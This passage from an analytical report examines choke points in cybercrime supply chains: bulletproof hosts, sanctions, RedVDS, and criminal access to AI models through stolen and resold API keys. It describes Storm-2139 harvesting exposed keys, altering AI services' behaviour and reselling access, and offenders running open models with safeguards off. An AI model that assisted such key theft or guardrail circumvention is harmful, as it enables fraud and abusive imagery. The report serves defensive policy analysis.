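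Customers paid for the servers in advance and got no refund if the real hosting company shut one down, so they rented for short periods. Those with the riskiest uses typically rented a server for a month, and if it was shut down early, they typically lost only six days of paid time. Even in the worst-affected category, hosting companies shut down only 23 percent of the servers before the lease ended.

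The prices were also surprisingly low. A typical virtual server cost $35 a month if it allowed abuse and $25 if it did not. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the whole period, and Noroozian and colleagues estimate its profit at well under $280,000, or less than $40,000 a year. They conclude that its supply chain had few choke points, but that a small increase in costs might have made the business unsustainable.

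The figures suggest a fragile business, since a 9 percent rise in costs would have wiped out even a profit of $280,000. But if all bulletproof hosts faced the same rise, they could raise their prices. A ransomware affiliate would not notice paying $38 for a server instead of $35, though spammers who earn very little from each message might. MaxiDed's owners also earned income from a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. It ran on MaxiDed's servers and left about $400,000 in bills unpaid, so the hosting business's accounts probably understate what the owners earned.

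Payments were once a more promising target. MaxiDed relied heavily on one payment company, WebMoney, and had growing trouble with PayPal from 2015. By the time police intervened, the opportunity to cut off payments had largely passed, as it had with booters, because customers could pay in many cryptocurrencies and Bitcoin was about to become the largest source of revenue.

### Sanctions on hosts since 2025

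Governments have since turned to sanctions, which they can use against hosts in countries where Western police can't make arrests. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February 2025 for leasing internet addresses to LockBit affiliates, according to Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025). In July the US sanctioned Aeza Group, a host in St Petersburg. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* lists ransomware groups, password thieves and a Russian drug market among Aeza's customers.

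Such sanctions freeze any property the company has in the United States and generally forbid Americans to deal with it. Aeza needed legitimate partners more than MaxiDed's customers did. It leased internet addresses through a British branch, and The Hacker News (2025) describes a cryptocurrency wallet that received money from a payment processor and sent it to various exchanges. A company that provides Aeza with any of these services now risks a US penalty, even if it did not know who its customer was.

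Aeza seems to have found a way around the sanctions within five months. That November, the three governments sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land, and accused Aeza of rebranding and moving its infrastructure through front companies, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. The Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) identifies one of these companies as Hypercore, which the governments also sanctioned.

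The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) predicts that the action against Media Land will make it harder for criminals to plan attacks and profit from them. There is no count of attacks to test this prediction. Sanctions probably do make it harder for a host to operate, because a new front needs new contracts, new addresses and customers who believe it is the same business. Aeza's quick reappearance suggests that it could meet those needs.

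Sanctions may work better alongside seizures. In May 2026, European police took down First VPN, a service that helped ransomware groups hide their location. In July, the US sanctioned its administrator and a seller of crypters, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). In the Netherlands, authorities seized 800 servers from a rebranded host, Stark Industries, about a year after the European Union sanctioned it. NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* puts the servers' potential value at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is hard to believe, because at MaxiDed's median price for a dedicated server that allowed abuse, all 800 would have rented for about $117,000 a month.

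The hosting market can still become concentrated for a time. In October 2026 the FBI seized the domain of Virtualine, which had boasted on a hacking forum about ignoring abuse. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine had received almost one-fifth of the illicit money that researchers tracked that year, presumably among hosts of this kind. But a large share of sales does not necessarily mean that a host controls a scarce supply. The Justice Department's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) announces the seizure of a single web address, and *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) lists five other names that the business used.

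### RedVDS and the price of a disposable computer

RedVDS rented out virtual computers from $24 a month, about what MaxiDed had charged for a server that didn't allow abuse. It ran unlicensed copies of Windows, which presumably helped keep the price down. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft shuts down RedVDS cybercrime subscription service*, in one month more than 2,600 of these computers together sent Microsoft's customers an average of a million phishing messages a day. At the lowest price, renting them would have cost about $2 for every thousand messages.

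Criminals also used the computers to host scams and watch stolen mailboxes for invoices whose payments they could divert. They often used AI tools alongside the computers to pick out valuable targets and write realistic email threads, and in hundreds of cases they used cloned voices or altered video. The AI tools were separate from RedVDS, so its customers could commit fraud by combining an ordinary criminal service with AI they had found elsewhere. Both routes by which AI reaches offenders were therefore in use on the same cheap computers.

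The action in January 2026 was unusually broad, targeting the computers that customers were using as well as the website that sold the service. Euronews' *European schools and businesses hit as Microsoft disrupts global cybercrime subscription service* describes lawsuits in the US and Britain, German police seizing the main server behind the website, and an effort with Europol to take down rented servers across Europe.

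Microsoft links RedVDS to compromised accounts at more than 191,000 organisations since September 2025 and to about $40 million in reported US fraud losses since March 2025. These figures indicate how widely criminals used RedVDS, but not how much crime its loss prevented. The best clue to that is the volume of Tycoon 2FA emails, which dropped in January and partly recovered in February. If the loss of RedVDS caused much of the drop, its customers seem to have found other computers within weeks.

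### From model developer to buyer

An offender needs access to an account to use a commercial AI model, and there may be several intermediaries between the offender and the company that made the model. Businesses usually access a model through a cloud account and an API key. Someone who steals the key can use it, sell it, or build a tool around it.

| Link in the chain | Who can break it | How an offender can replace it |
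|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, through guardrails | Another developer's model, or an open-weight one |
| Cloud account | The developer or cloud company | A new account in another name |
| Stolen or resold key | The key's owner or the cloud company | Another key |
| Packaged tool | Courts, police, web hosts | A new website or another seller |

Sophos found people selling access to AI models. One offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another advertised cheap access to several models at once. Both sellers were new to the underground markets, yet their posts quickly attracted interest and endorsements. Sophos did not confirm that the keys worked, and some supposed resellers are scammers. The NCSC's report of attackers who used illegal resellers in autumn 2026 is better evidence that some of this trade is real.

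Keys come from many places, since any company can carelessly leave one on a public website, but each key works only as long as one cloud company accepts it. MaxiDed's merchants could place a customer with any of 394 hosting companies, whereas somebody who wants a particular closed model has to get past its developer or one of a few authorised cloud companies. In theory, this makes access to the best models a much better choke point than hosting.

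### What Microsoft did about Storm-2139

Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 shows how a company can use that control. Masada, a lawyer at Microsoft, writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group collected customers' keys from public websites. It used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's, and altered what the services would do. It then resold the access with detailed instructions.

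Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them at various prices, and users, who mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities. As in other such services, one person's technical work served many customers. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described a system with more than 3,500 users, but the number may be wrong because suspected members of the group were sending such emails to blame one another.

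Microsoft cancelled the stolen access and added safeguards. It sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website central to the operation. The seizure helped it gather evidence, and it later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members of the group speculated about who would be identified next, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

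Microsoft treats this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. It probably did damage trust within the group, much as the police messages to LockBit's affiliates did. But members' fear is weak evidence that abuse fell, and Microsoft doesn't say how many images were made before and after, or how many users moved to another seller. Its wider claim about deterrence is plausible for people in Britain, whom a court can easily reach, and less so for those in Iran.

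### Bans, identity checks and watching for resale

Banning an account takes little time or money, and its effect depends on how hard the account is to replace. Suppose a reseller pays $30 for a stolen key and shares it among 50 customers. If the key lasts a month, it costs 60 cents per customer. If the cloud company cancels each key after three days and finding another takes a day, the reseller needs seven or eight keys a month, which cost about $4.50 per customer. That is still far less than the €109 a month that WormGPT charged, but the service is down a quarter of the time, and customers may decide it is a scam.

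The numbers are invented, but PayPal's action against booters had a similar effect. Faster bans hurt a reseller mainly by interrupting its service more often, so a company that cancels a suspicious key within hours should achieve much more than one that takes a month. A ban that follows a successful attack, as in the Mexican case, comes too late for the victims. Anthropic banned 832 accounts in a year, which is therefore evidence of effort, and perhaps of inconvenience to criminals, but doesn't show how many crimes the bans prevented.

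Identity checks would make it harder for a banned offender to open another account. They would not stop Storm-2139's method, which relied on keys stolen from genuine customers who could have passed any check. Stricter checks could increase the demand for stolen keys. Criminals also sell false documents and deepfakes to get past these checks. Law-abiding users, such as students and small businesses, would have to hand over more personal data.

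A company can also look for signs of resale, such as a key that suddenly receives far more requests, from many more places, than its owner's business would explain. But an honest company with a popular app also serves thousands of strangers through one key, so resale can be hard to tell from normal use. The owner, who pays the bill, has good reason to help by setting a spending limit. Cloud companies could also search public websites for exposed keys and cancel them before criminals find them. That seems the most promising measure against this kind of theft, because it removes the supply of keys rather than pursuing each seller.

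All these measures work better if companies share what they learn. One seller that Sophos found offered models from three developers in a single thread. If only one developer cancels its keys, customers can still use the other two developers' models.

Lawsuits are slower than cancelling stolen keys, but they can identify people and take down the tools that make a stolen key useful to a beginner. They seem best suited to a small group of skilled creators with many customers. Suing someone who works alone with one stolen key would cost far more than cancelling the key.

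So far, the evidence that these measures reduce crime is indirect. Forum members complain about guardrails and bans, and some pay for access that they could get with an ordinary account if those restrictions didn't exist. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how long stolen keys keep working and what share of the abuse stops when they cancel one. Forum prices for keys would also be a useful check, because effective enforcement should raise them.

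### When offenders run the model themselves

Open-weight models could make much of this effort pointless, because people can run them without an account or key. Sophos describes a forum member who recommended Metatron, a free security-testing assistant that runs entirely on the user's computer. It examines information about a target, identifies weaknesses and suggests ways to exploit them. Because Metatron runs locally and is a legitimate tool, there is no cloud service to cancel and no criminal seller to arrest.

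Defenders of access controls can reply that open models are not as good as commercial ones, and some evidence from the market supports this. Storm-2139's customers wanted stolen access to a commercial service even though free image generators existed, and in 2026 people were still interested in keys for Claude and ChatGPT. Forum members have also complained about open models.

How much the quality of the model matters depends on the crime. EvilTokens used Llama to summarise stolen mail, and a better model would have added little. Controls on the most advanced models will therefore do little to prevent invoice fraud or romance scams. They matter more for preventing the takeover of protected networks, which only the newest closed models have managed in AISI's tests.

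Even there, the protection is temporary, because in late 2026 the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is nine months, an open model should be able to take over AISI's small, weakly defended network by early 2027, and its hardened network later that year. An offender with an open model can also work with the safeguards off, as AISI's testers did. The delay is still valuable if companies use it to fix their systems, but access controls can't replace those fixes.

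Running costs are another obstacle, though they may favour sellers. A large open model needs much more powerful hardware than a $24 virtual computer. If suitable hardware costs $3,000 a month, few small-time offenders will rent it, but a seller with 60 customers can cover the rent with $50 a month from each. Cheap open models could then lead to more criminal AI services.

A seller of this kind would still need hosting and a way to get paid, so police and companies can try to cut off either one. Such efforts have a mixed record, since MaxiDed's merchants could choose from hundreds of hosting companies and criminals readily pay each other in cryptocurrency. Companies that rent out advanced AI chips are probably fewer and easier to supervise than ordinary hosts. However, some businesses sell access to open models by the request, so an offender may not need to rent a whole machine. Those businesses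 can ban the offender, but only if they look for misuse, and the model's developer can't do it for them.

Someone who runs a small model on a home computer needs none of these suppliers for the AI itself. He may still need a server to attack from, and if he wants money, he has to collect it from a victim and turn it into something he can spend. Only the older controls on hosting and payment still apply to him.
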